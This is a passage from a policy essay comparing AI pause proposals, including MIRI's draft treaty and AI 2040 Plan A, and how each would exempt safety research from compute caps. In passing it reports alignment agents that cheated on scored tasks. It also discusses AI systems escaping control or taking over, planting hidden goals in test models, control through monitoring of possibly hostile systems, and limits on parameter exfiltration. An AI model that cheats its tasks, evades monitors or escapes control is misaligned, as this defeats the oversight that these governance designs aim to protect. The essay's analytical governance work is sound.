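Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues also review, lets a joint laboratory exceed the ordinary threshold but adds a limit of 250 times that threshold, above which nobody may train.

| Design | Ordinary limit | Who may go above it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | $10^{25}$ FLOP, $10^{12}$ parameters, or expected capabilities above GPT-4 | Any developer | A guarantee of safety |
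| Scholefield and colleagues | The institutes choose it | Any developer | The institutes find the risk acceptable |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | The consortium | It must prove each model safe before building a stronger one |
| Miotti's draft treaty | $10^{24}$ FLOP | Nobody | The agency may lift the limit on compelling evidence |
| Bilge's draft treaty | $10^{23}$ FLOP | The joint laboratory | It must stay below $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

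### The dilemma for an exempted laboratory

When Miotti's co-author posted the draft treaty online, a commenter called the consortium in the policy paper a very bad idea and was glad the treaty did not mention it. The commenter wrote that a cap is justified because nobody knows how to build AGI safely. They argued that if a system escapes human control, it makes no difference whether OpenAI, the US military or an international organisation built it, and security around the building will not help.

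The commenter then argued that the cap creates a problem wherever it is set. If it is low enough that runs just above it are known to be safe, states will want to make those runs for their own critical projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure those runs are safe, they are unsafe for the consortium too. The commenter also argued that people can accept a line that nobody may cross, even to cure cancer or protect national security, but will not accept being told that something is too dangerous for them and fine for a more responsible group.

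The claim about low caps is easier to answer because knowledge can change during a pause. If the consortium shows that runs up to, for example, $10^{25}$ FLOP are safe, the cap can rise for everyone, as states wanted. The problem remains if a run is safe only under the consortium's conditions, perhaps because the model could help someone make a weapon if it left the laboratory. States would still want that model, and a share of the proceeds may not satisfy them.

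If nobody can be sure that a run is safe, defenders of the consortium can argue only that it would take less risk than others would. Part of the difference is the number of runs. If each run above the cap independently has a probability $q$ of ending in disaster, then $n$ runs carry a total risk of $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q$ at 1 per cent (again an invented figure), thirty runs by competing companies carry a 26 per cent risk and three runs by one laboratory about 3 per cent. The commenter could fairly reply that 3 per cent is still intolerable when the disaster is human extinction. That reply is strongest if the world would otherwise keep the cap permanently. If states would eventually lift it anyway, somebody will make the dangerous runs, and it matters whether they have learned anything by then.

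Hausenloy and colleagues also expect the consortium to lower $q$ itself by going slowly. This depends on the rule that each model must be provably safe before a stronger one follows, and Miotti admits that such proof does not exist. If the consortium kept the rule, it would stop at the first step, and the exemption would yield little beyond careful study of GPT-4-class models. If it relaxed the rule, it would be making runs of uncertain safety, and its own researchers would help decide whether to continue.

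Security is the weakest reply to this objection. The planned laboratory would have no internet connection, and its staff would work in separate compartments, under secrecy agreements enforced by prison and clauses barring similar work afterwards. Those measures address theft, which the commenter was not worried about. They might slow a system that tried to get out, but no one knows by how much. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which hid its purpose from the public despite a staff of about 130,000. However, Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the bomb.

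Secrecy also makes the exemption less useful to anyone outside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example of why it would be necessary. The consortium's safety research might find a way to get the same ability from a smaller and more understandable model. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models and make them much more capable, so the efficiency term $a(t)$ would jump for everyone. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member states. They concede that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, which is closer to the inspected sites in some plans from 2026.

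### The atomic precedent and the removal of rivalry

The best argument for a single laboratory is that work outside it would need little inspection. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal made this argument about atomic energy in the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every intrinsically dangerous operation in the nuclear field. Nations and their citizens could do the safe work under licence, with minimal inspection.

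The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors could not police nations that were competing at dangerous work. If nations lost the legal right to do that work, the rivalry would end and the problem would become "both hopeful and manageable". Any national plant of the dangerous kind would also be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to find out what its owners intended. The same would be true of AI. Under a licence scheme, inspectors who find a huge training run must check whether it matches its safety case. If only the consortium may exceed the cap, they need only check who is running it, and a claim that the run is for safety makes no difference.

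The committee also gave its Authority a research exemption to study atomic explosives, mainly so that the Authority would remain the best-informed body in the field. Without that knowledge, it could not tell dangerous work from safe work. A pause agency would similarly need to know where to set a compute cap as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. An agency can make that adjustment by testing small models if the efficiency trend continues smoothly. But to find out whether a new danger begins above the cap, somebody has to train models above it.

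The analogy is weaker on accidents. In 1946 the main fear was that governments would use the weapons, and physicists understood fairly well what would set one off. People who fear losing control of AI worry about the experiment itself, and ending competition between states does not make a very capable model behave safely. The 1946 argument does give a reason why it matters who runs the laboratory, since a lone laboratory has less reason to hurry, but it offers no way to know that a particular run is safe.

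Experience since then does not settle whether a monopoly would hold. The Soviet Union blocked a version of the plan at the United Nations, which somewhat supports the commenter's view that states will not let a supposedly more responsible body do what they themselves are forbidden to do. The draft compute-cap treaty lets any state withdraw on six months' notice, and by Finke's account the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A state could leave with staff trained in the consortium and have a data centre ready before its obligations ended. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* suggests that a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misaligned systems, but that more participants could make secrets harder to keep, and a more bureaucratic project could make incompetent mistakes that end in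 an AI takeover. Forethought still tentatively favours an international project over the alternatives it thinks feasible.

### A research exclusion already in law

The European Union's AI Act exempts research based on its purpose, without requiring a licence or limiting its size. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if they were specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it is put on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions.

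Article 2(6) does not exempt a model that a company both studies and sells. The exemption is otherwise generous, since companies can use it as easily as universities can, without applying to anybody. The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and it presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP pose such a risk. A model trained with a hundred times that compute would still be exempt from those duties if it were used only for research.

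The EU can allow this because the Act does not cap training. It mostly regulates AI systems and models that reach the market or go into use. A company gains little by calling its work research before that point, and afterward the exclusion no longer applies. In a pause, the same wording would let any company train at any scale as long as it sold nothing. A company could even argue that a model it uses only for AI research, including research on its successor, is solely for research and development.

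## Case-by-case exemptions in the MIRI draft agreement

Dozens of existing models exceed the cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. A research exclusion as broad as the EU's would largely undo that cap. Aaron Scher and his three co-authors chose to let an international body grant specific exceptions.

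Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states in a halt that could last for decades, to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI). Article II(2) defines ASI as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article III creates two bodies to run the halt. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, sets policy. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall.

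### The thresholds

Article IV(1) bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training runs above $10^{23}$. For runs from $10^{22}$ up to those limits, Article IV(2) requires the developer's government to report each run in advance, and each run must be approved and monitored. Below $10^{22}$, Article IV(3) lets anyone train without permission. The drafters calculate that sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to reach $10^{24}$. Article V requires the owner of any larger cluster to keep it in a declared facility.

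The limit for post-training is lower because, by the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed $10^{24}$ by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can limit how much people change them. Article II(7) therefore treats any training of a model older than the agreement as post-training.

Scher and his co-authors set the threshold for the main ban slightly below the August 2025 frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. They don't expect models below the threshold to be dangerous with current algorithms, but they want a margin in case the algorithms improve. They describe all their numbers as best guesses that need more study.

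The draft agreement is unclear about whether several runs on one model count together toward its compute limits. Articles II(8) and II(9) apply the limits to each run, while the notes to Article II describe them as limits on the total operations used to train an AI. If the limits apply to each run, a company could retrain an old model three times, using $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each time, and stay within them.

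Under Article II(2)(a), the coalition assumes that a developer who breaks the limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. A laboratory that trained a large model only to study deception would therefore need permission beforehand, because it could not defend itself by proving its motive.

### The exemption in Article IV(4)

Under Article IV(4), the technical body may authorise "specific carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for others that the Director-General deems safe. A carveout can allow a run above $10^{24}$ FLOP under the technical body's oversight. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP.

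The Executive Council doesn't have to vote on an exemption, but Article III(3)(c)(ii) lets each Council member veto any decision of the technical body. An exemption therefore stands unless the United States or China objects. The draft sets no deadline for a veto and does not require the objecting state to give reasons.

The word "specific" could mean a single run or a whole class of runs. An authorisation for "safety evaluations of language models up to $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP" would fit the wording and create a standing exemption that any company could try to use. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives "narrow safety or medical purposes" as examples of what the technical body might authorise, so the drafters probably intend small exemptions, but "narrow" does not appear in Article IV(4).

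The clause also omits post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, though it mentions runs above the general ban. A team that wanted to retrain an existing frontier model with $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would have to argue that the general wording about activities covers the work. Yet retraining a model that thousands of people already use may be less risky than building a new one.

Before any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP starts, Article IV(2)(b) also requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at the training facility and give written approval. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only methods from the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains under Article IV(5).

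The list covers anything that changes a model's parameters, including architectures, data generation and reinforcement learning algorithms. Prompting is exempt because it does not change them. If inspectors find an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized run, they have evidence that somebody has been doing forbidden research.

If a new alignment method changes how a model learns, the technical body would have to add it to the list too before anyone could try it above $10^{22}$ FLOP. The draft has no procedure for approving a method for one project only, so listing it would let every developer with an approved run use it. Researchers could still test the method on smaller models if the separate restrictions on research allow it.

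### Controlled and banned research

Article VIII restricts research of any size if it would materially advance the world towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Article VIII(1)(a) covers training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the compute they need. The other restricted categories are distributed training that could escape monitoring, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs.

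Under Article VIII(3), a Research Controls division within the technical body classifies restricted research as either Controlled or Banned. States may allow Controlled Research if they monitor it and let the division review it. They must prevent Banned Research, and Article VIII(4) forbids them to fund, teach, publish or host it. The draft contains no criterion for deciding which class a project belongs in.

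Article VIII(2) permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Alignment research is usually about general-purpose systems, so that paragraph does not cover it. Article VIII does not restrict alignment research as such either, so its status depends on its side effects. A defence against jailbreaks would almost certainly be unrestricted, but RLHF might have been restricted because it made a small model more useful to customers than one a hundred times larger.

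Researchers who are unsure can ask the division for a ruling or request a change to the categories under Article VIII(5). This procedure is better than those in most earlier treaty drafts, but applicants would have to disclose a method to ask whether they may develop it.

To check that states are enforcing the ban, Article IX(2)(a) suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to do restricted work or now work close to it. States would also track where these researchers work. The United States and China could place permanent auditors inside high-risk organisations, which the draft describes as former AI research organisations and those with projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A safety team at a frontier company would fit both descriptions. Auditors who saw the work every day would at least be better able to judge its purpose than an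 official reading an application.

The drafters think this is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an unfinished version of the treaty, Scher (2025) was less confident. He called verification of the research ban one of the plan's big question marks and said, "I'm not actually sure if this all works." He also warned that counting researchers helps only while humans do most of the research. The alignment agents that Anthropic tested in 2026 are an early example of this problem, since the employment records of the staff who started them contain little information about the agents' work.

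American courts might also object. The drafters' precedent for restricting ideas is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment somebody produces it. As Scher pointed out, the courts have never settled whether this violates the First Amendment. An alignment researcher could sue if the division banned a paper's method and so prevented its publication, and the result would be hard to predict.

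### Alignment research in the two versions

None of the agreement's fifteen articles mentions alignment research. The phrase "safety evaluations" in Article IV(4) comes closest, but evaluations test models, while much alignment research tries to change them. Under Article VII(6), the technical body leads research into better ways of monitoring chips and states must support it, but no article requires anyone to fund alignment research.

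The paper discusses alignment research outside the treaty text. It lists a strong alignment field among the possible conditions for ending the halt, and an appendix describes a stage, after the agreement takes effect, in which the world works on alignment and related problems. MIRI also presents the agreement as a way to gain time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. So the drafters want this research to happen, but the treaty's obligations do not include it.

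An earlier version, *Article IV*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. It has the same thresholds and examples of exempted activities, and it does not name alignment research either, but its procedures differ.

| Question | *Article IV* on the book's website | Article IV of the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
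| Who grants an exemption? | The agency, after a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it |
| What if officials don't answer a report of a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP? | The run has approval after 30 days, unless the agency extends the review | The run cannot start without written approval |
| Can anyone appeal against delay? | Yes, a state can go to the Director or the Council | Article IV provides no appeal |
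| Which techniques may developers use? | Article IV has no list | Only those on the list |
| Who receives details of declared runs? | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation | The United States and China |

Under the earlier rules, six votes on a nine-member council would have been enough to approve an exemption over American or Chinese opposition. The November version gives each country a veto and lets it refuse again through its inspectors. It also removes the rule that protected applicants if the agency never replied. The agreement gives the two countries central roles because neither would accept the other's word, but a safety team in a third country would now depend on both.

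### An application for a test model

Suppose researchers want to plant a hidden goal in a model during pretraining and test whether their method for detecting deception can find it. They need $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. Under the drafters' assumptions about chip performance, 1,000 H100s would finish the run in about 35 days. The researchers can't study DeepSeek-V3 instead, because they need to know exactly what training put into the model.

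Anyone seeking a carveout would first have to work out how to apply, because the draft does not state who may request one, what evidence the request must contain or how long the technical body has to answer. Article IV(2) requires their government to report the training run, and without that government's support they probably could not begin.

The Director-General would then have to decide whether the project counts as a safety evaluation. Running the detector on the finished model clearly would. Training a model with a harmful goal is more doubtful, and the draft does not define "safety evaluation". If the project did not qualify, the researchers would need the Director-General to deem the activity safe, and the draft sets no standard for that judgement. They could promise containment, but Article IV(4) does not specify whether the Director-General should assess the model, the security of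 the building or what the staff will learn.

If the technical body approved, the United States or China could still veto the carveout. Neither would have to object on safety grounds.

The method would also need to comply with Article VIII. If the Research Controls division classified the training technique as Banned Research, the researchers would face conflicting rules, because Article IV(4) allows carveouts from the training limits but does not mention the research ban. A cautious government would assume that the ban still applies.

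The report and the site visit come next. The researchers must hand over all their training code, give officials supervised access to all their data, and estimate the FLOP. Read literally, the rules on inspectors and permitted techniques also apply to a run of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, because it is above $10^{22}$. Both inspectors must sign. One could argue that "oversight" by the technical body replaces these steps for exempted runs, but the draft contains no such provision. If one inspector refused, the researchers' government could raise a dispute under Article XI. The dispute would go to the Executive Council, where the refusing inspector's government has a vote and decisions need consensus.

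Once the run began, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it could order a pause if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This experiment is supposed to produce worrisome behaviour, so the researchers would want a list of expected behaviours approved in advance. The draft has no procedure for this, although Article IV(2)(a) lets officials pre-approve small changes to the training method.

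The draft has fewer rules for exempted models after training ends. Article XIII lets the technical body test models from declared runs within Article IV's limits, but it is unclear whether an exempted model counts as within them. No provision covers how long the researchers may keep the parameters, whether they must destroy them, or who may run the model. The researchers could publish their findings unless the division had classified the underlying method as banned.

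Article IV(2)(g) also leaves a loophole. A state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, but the run may resume if the technical body approves. The paragraph mentions neither the Director-General's finding of safety nor the inspectors' signatures. A developer who started without permission might therefore face fewer written conditions than one who applied. That developer would be taking a serious risk, however, because Article XII lets other states respond to suspected ASI development with sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

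### What a leaked method would be worth

The draft limits the researchers' methods as well as the size of their model because of the efficiency term $a(t)$. The drafters rely on a 2024 estimate that it triples each year, so $a(t) = 3^t$ and two years of progress give

$$10^{24} \times 3^2 = 9 \times 10^{24}.$$

A legal training run at the cap would produce a model that would once have taken $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. To hold capabilities steady, the technical body would have to cut the cap to about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

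The effect on small clusters is more worrying because nobody inspects them. With methods nine times as efficient, sixteen H100s could match their two-year run in about 81 days. To offset three years of progress, the limit would have to fall from sixteen chips to 0.6 of a chip. MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so that limit would equal roughly two to six home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try.

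This calculation overstates what one safety experiment could leak. The threefold trend comes from a whole industry competing in the open, and Article VIII would stop much of that work. But progress is uneven. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. An alignment team could stumble on something similar. Article IX(1)(c) requires states to set up secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

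The approval process would itself leak information about exempted research. Officials read the code of every run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, and Article X(4)(b) forbids the technical body to withhold any information from the United States or China. Both governments would therefore learn the details of the best exempted work from every country. Inspectors may not carry away storage devices, and the technical body must guard against data being copied, but inspectors can still remember useful ideas. If one of the two states later left the agreement, Article XV would oblige it to surrender or disable its large clusters, but it would keep the knowledge its officials had gained.

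### Automated alignment research

If AI systems could do alignment research quickly, a short pause might be enough, the exemption for human-led experiments would matter less, and the case for halting development for decades would be weaker. OpenAI's former Superalignment team aimed to have AI systems do this research, and Anthropic's alignment researchers are pursuing the same goal now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a reply to this argument, both in the original and in the version its drafters presented at a 2026 conference.

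The drafters accept that such a plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are today, but they object to relying on it. Early human-level systems may not be clever enough to solve superintelligence alignment quickly, and systems that are clever enough would be more dangerous to build. The early systems would also have to be aligned already, or people would need a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones. The drafters consider each possibility unlikely on its face, and they doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either one even if it were true.

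When the drafters wrote this, they could say that no company had published a detailed plan. Anthropic's 2026 experiments have since supplied some of that detail. They don't refute the drafters' argument, which concerns harder problems than the narrow, scored ones the agents worked on. The agents also cheated, which supports the worry about getting honest work from an unaligned system.

MIRI's agreement would allow small experiments of this kind, since they stay under its monitoring threshold and Article IV does not limit the use of finished models. The drafters could leave that gap because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence closer just by running. They accept that governments would also have to control the use of any model that could substantially automate AI development. Alignment agents would then need an exemption from those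 controls, but Article IV(4) provides exemptions only for training.

### Undefined safety, national vetoes and the way out

The draft agreement has no test for "safe", which gives the Director-General wide discretion. An official who feared blame could refuse every exemption, and one who sympathised with industry could approve nearly any that neither veto power opposed. The drafters' general answer is that they left many details for later annexes, just as inspectors and individual states worked out the details of nuclear inspections after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also note that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A precise test might therefore give false assurance, but the Director-General's decisions would be subject to the same uncertainty.

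As a partial test, officials could compare each proposed model with models that people can already download. If the hypothetical researchers used only methods from DeepSeek-V3's time, their model would probably be no more capable than DeepSeek-V3, and refusing the run because of its capabilities would not make anyone safer. The planted goal would need separate precautions. This test would allow a good deal of research between the cap and the old frontier, but it would not help anyone who wanted to go beyond existing models.

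The vetoes are harder to fix. China might block an American laboratory's experiment because it suspected a hidden weapons project, or to win a concession on chip exports. The argument for the vetoes is that neither state would join if the other could approve its own exceptions. The drafters also value the consensus rule because it makes the agreement resistant to short-term pressure to weaken it. Still, a state with a strong safety programme would lose its influence over the exemption its researchers needed most, unless the United States and China invited it onto the Council.

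The most serious problem is that the halt could hinder the research needed to end it. The drafters' possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. The first two depend on research, some of which Article VIII could restrict and some of which would need training runs above the cap.

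The drafters' partial answer is the research they would still allow. Researchers could study all existing large models, retrain them with up to $10^{23}$ FLOP once inspectors approved, and train small models freely. That could support a serious research field. But the drafters also believe that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers can't safely use a run above the cap to confirm that their methods work on those problems, so an exemption would not help. Scientists would have to reach agreement based on theory and smaller models. If the drafters are wrong, and the hard problems appear at intermediate sizes where failure is survivable, the narrow exemption would keep researchers from the evidence they needed.

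The drafters also suggest that the world might create a globally monitored AI development project before lifting the limits. Such a project would bring back the dilemma of a consortium exempt from rules that bind everyone else.

None of these conditions is in the treaty's articles. Article XV(1) gives the agreement unlimited duration, and Article XIV requires a review conference every three years but leaves amendments to a consensus of the Executive Council. A state that wanted to end the halt would therefore need its rival's vote, just as it would have needed its rival's consent for each large experiment during the halt.

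## Supervised research sites in AI 2040 and the hardwired pause

MIRI's draft would stop most large-scale AI research and let officials approve projects one at a time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, would let such research continue, but only in data centres that both the United States and China can inspect. It proposed this in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The story is a recommendation, though its authors think it plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen.

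Three months later, a group of academics proposed a pause that would rely on chip design, with a possible exception for research in what they call scientific preserves. Both plans would exempt research based on where it is done.

### From a halt to slow scaling

In the story, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models. Inspectors would probably enforce the halt by checking that the declared chips do only inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The halt lasts about six months, and the project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* equates it with a ban on compute-intensive AI research and development.

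That ban has no exemption for safety research, though researchers could presumably still query existing models and run small experiments, since neither is compute-intensive training. The same group's proposal for a pause in one country, *How to pace the US frontier*, could be stricter. One way to enforce that pause would be to require companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, which, read literally, would leave none for their own safety teams. The AI Futures Project treats this requirement as a stopgap until rules exist that allow training to resume.

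During the halt, the two governments take control of the chip supply. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself, describes the process in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so auditors can follow new chips to licensed buyers. They can trace older chips through sales records and the heavy power use of the buildings that house them. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which they would move to licensed data centres, or "whitesites". Each side could send auditors to the other's sites and install monitoring equipment, which Alexander thinks would take a year or two to develop.

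Training then resumes, and from the early 2030s the governments let it speed up. Existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still build and sell the models, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the best human experts, the governments stop raising the ceiling. Large numbers of those systems then work on alignment. Once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, which AI 2040 guesses could happen around 2040, they give the systems control over things such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes after that.

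### Inside a research site

The transparency plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference centres run only approved models and serve chatbots, robots and most AI agents. Research centres contain everything needed to produce new model parameters, including training runs and experiments. Tech companies would still own and operate them, on shared campuses where American and Chinese monitors make sure each company logs its work.

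AI systems that do AI research must also run in the research centres, because they need direct access to the compute there and staff can control them more closely. A cap on training would not cover this work. The alignment agents Anthropic tested in 2026 would have to run in a research centre, even though each of their experiments needed only one chip.

At the start of 2029 in the story, the world has compute equivalent to about 200 million H100 chips, and about half of it is used for AI research and development. The transparency plan reserves none of this compute for safety. Anyone may buy compute in the research centres and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as company staff. Safety researchers outside the companies would gain a great deal, since in 2026 only a small fraction of qualified people can work with the newest models. They would still have to pay for their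 compute, and a company with a product to sell could afford much more.

Model parameters stay in a sealed database where no human may look at them directly, and the site limits all outgoing information to about one megabyte per second. Alexander writes that stealing a model's parameters at this rate would take decades, but the time depends on the model's size. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about twelve days to send. The site also copies everything it sends out to a public database, which is better protection because a thief would have to disguise the parameters as something else.

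### Why research would continue

Alexander opposes a long, complete stop mainly because he thinks the agreement would probably collapse before anyone had made use of it. He points to arms control. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and its successor lasted a few decades, but the successor was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the United States and China did nothing for fifty years, they would probably end up racing again. He therefore wants them to finish the necessary work within a decade or two.

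Hidden chips also limit the time available. According to a project estimate quoted beneath *Additional research for Plan A*, a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, not accounting for later detection. That many chips would reach MIRI's cap in about eleven minutes.

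A hidden cluster of that size would be a great advantage if everyone else had stopped at the cap. In Plan A, the legal projects have tens of times as much compute and keep improving, so the hidden cluster stays behind them for longer. Alexander reports a project estimate that the hidden cluster would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. But no inspection scheme would work if chips and algorithms improved until a university could train a dangerous system, and he thinks stopping that progress entirely could require authoritarian measures.

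More capable AI systems might also help to solve alignment. Alexander imagines systems at the level of top human experts doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work. These systems would have to do this work before anyone knew they were trustworthy, so the plan relies at that stage on control, meaning guards, searches and monitoring that should work even if the systems are hostile. AI systems from rival companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people.

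Researchers would also deliberately create misaligned models under extreme security and study what they do. Plan A permits the planted-goal experiment, which MIRI's draft may not have allowed.

This argument depends on keeping the systems at a level where control still works. Alexander says control would not work for superintelligence, and that this is why the pause comes at top-human level. Someone therefore has to measure when the systems reach that level and stop in time.

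### Sharing research between rivals

The transparency plan compares four regimes and favors the one it calls total research transparency. Companies would publish almost all their algorithms, code and experiments at once, withholding only parameters, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details. The next most open regime would keep researchers and their work inside a security boundary and let auditors publish edited reports. A stricter version would not let researchers or auditors leave the site. The fourth regime is the halt, which produces no large-scale research to share.

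Publishing code and logs would make it risky to pass off capabilities work as safety work. Suppose a company declares a large training run as a test of a new oversight method but uses it mainly to improve its next product. Auditors from two governments might miss this, but competitors, academics and other governments could also read the code and logs, and the company could not predict what analysis they would run.

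The company would also gain less from the trick, because any better method it found would reach its competitors immediately. The proposal's example is models that reason in a form people cannot read. Many researchers want to preserve readable reasoning because it helps them catch bad behaviour, but each company has a reason to explore unreadable alternatives before its rivals do. If everyone could see the results, a company would give up some ability to monitor its model and get no lasting advantage.

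But this protection is weaker when researchers sincerely consider their work safety research. Christiano and colleagues published their 2017 method, and it still made later commercial models more useful. Sharing can remove a company's private reason to misuse an exemption without reducing the capability gain. It also gives that gain to everyone, including hidden projects.

The authors estimate how much would leak. About 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would reach hidden projects under total transparency, 47 per cent with edited reports and 14 per cent with sealed sites. They call these very rough guesses and say that they are not security experts. Suppose legal research makes training $g$ times as efficient and a hidden project learns a share $\lambda$ of that progress, counted in doublings. Its own efficiency then rises by a factor of

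$$g^{\lambda}.$$

Two years at the threefold annual rate that MIRI's drafters use would give $g = 9$. The hidden project would then become 4.4 times as efficient under total transparency, 2.8 times with edited reports and 1.4 times with sealed sites. If regulators held legal progress to a single doubling, it would become only 1.6 times as efficient under total transparency. The authors' main answer to the leakage problem is therefore to restrict how fast companies discover better algorithms and let capabilities grow mostly through additional chips, which are much harder to smuggle than ideas.

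Openness could discourage some of the most useful safety research. *AI 2040* acknowledges that a company might avoid testing its models for misbehaviour if it could not keep embarrassing results private, encouraging "safety theater". It also expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the scheme. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues that outside auditing is a workable but more limited alternative. The article adds that anything short of full transparency would make AI systems harder to trust.

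### Who judges the safety cases

In Plan A, companies answer to regulators in their own countries, while the other side's auditors verify what happens in the data centres. The two governments also have to agree on how fast to raise the capability ceiling, which algorithms to ban, and which lines of research are worth the capabilities they bring. An official considering a safety exemption would face that last question too. AI 2040 gives the example of scalable oversight, which overlaps heavily with capabilities research.

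Today, officials who wanted expert advice on such a question would have to get it from the companies they regulate, because nobody else has the information. The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks because it regards bad regulation as a greater danger than hidden projects. Academics and competitors could find mistakes in a safety case, and courts could check whether a regulator had treated a company fairly, but none of them could approve or stop a run.

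The story describes one dispute in detail. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model acquire new abilities after its release. This would undermine safety cases, which at that point rest on tests done before release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi Jinping finally agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

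In Plan A, a practice ends up banned everywhere if a majority of nations, weighted by their bargaining power, think it unsafe. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this lets states quarrel without giving them a procedure for settling the dispute. International agreements usually narrow what states can fight over. The plan also deters cheating by leaving each country's data centres open to destruction by the other. The reviewer thinks governments would hesitate to accept that threat without knowing how they would settle smaller disagreements.

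An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even a loose arrangement with full transparency would be a big improvement on the present. The reviewer answered that the looseness would make states less likely to sign. He added that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas the alarm in AI would be a panel of quarrelling experts deciding that something dangerous might have happened.

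His criticism also applies to safety research. Monitoring equipment can show that a run took place and how large it was, but officials would still have to decide whether its purpose justified it, and the scenario gives no criteria for that decision. MIRI's draft, by contrast, settles disagreements by letting either country refuse. That rule may block good experiments, but applicants would at least know what a refusal means. Under Plan A, negotiators might trade away a small country's safety project in a deal over something else. Publishing results would also limit what a ban could achieve. In the scenario, companies and nonprofits around the world had already noticed the continual learning results by the time the presidents agreed to ban it.

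### Cheaper methods and continued scaling

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan focused too much on giant data centres. He said researchers who communicate freely might discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman system. He wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and make disclosing it a serious crime. Under his proposal, the United States and China would also keep officials constantly present in each other's laboratories.

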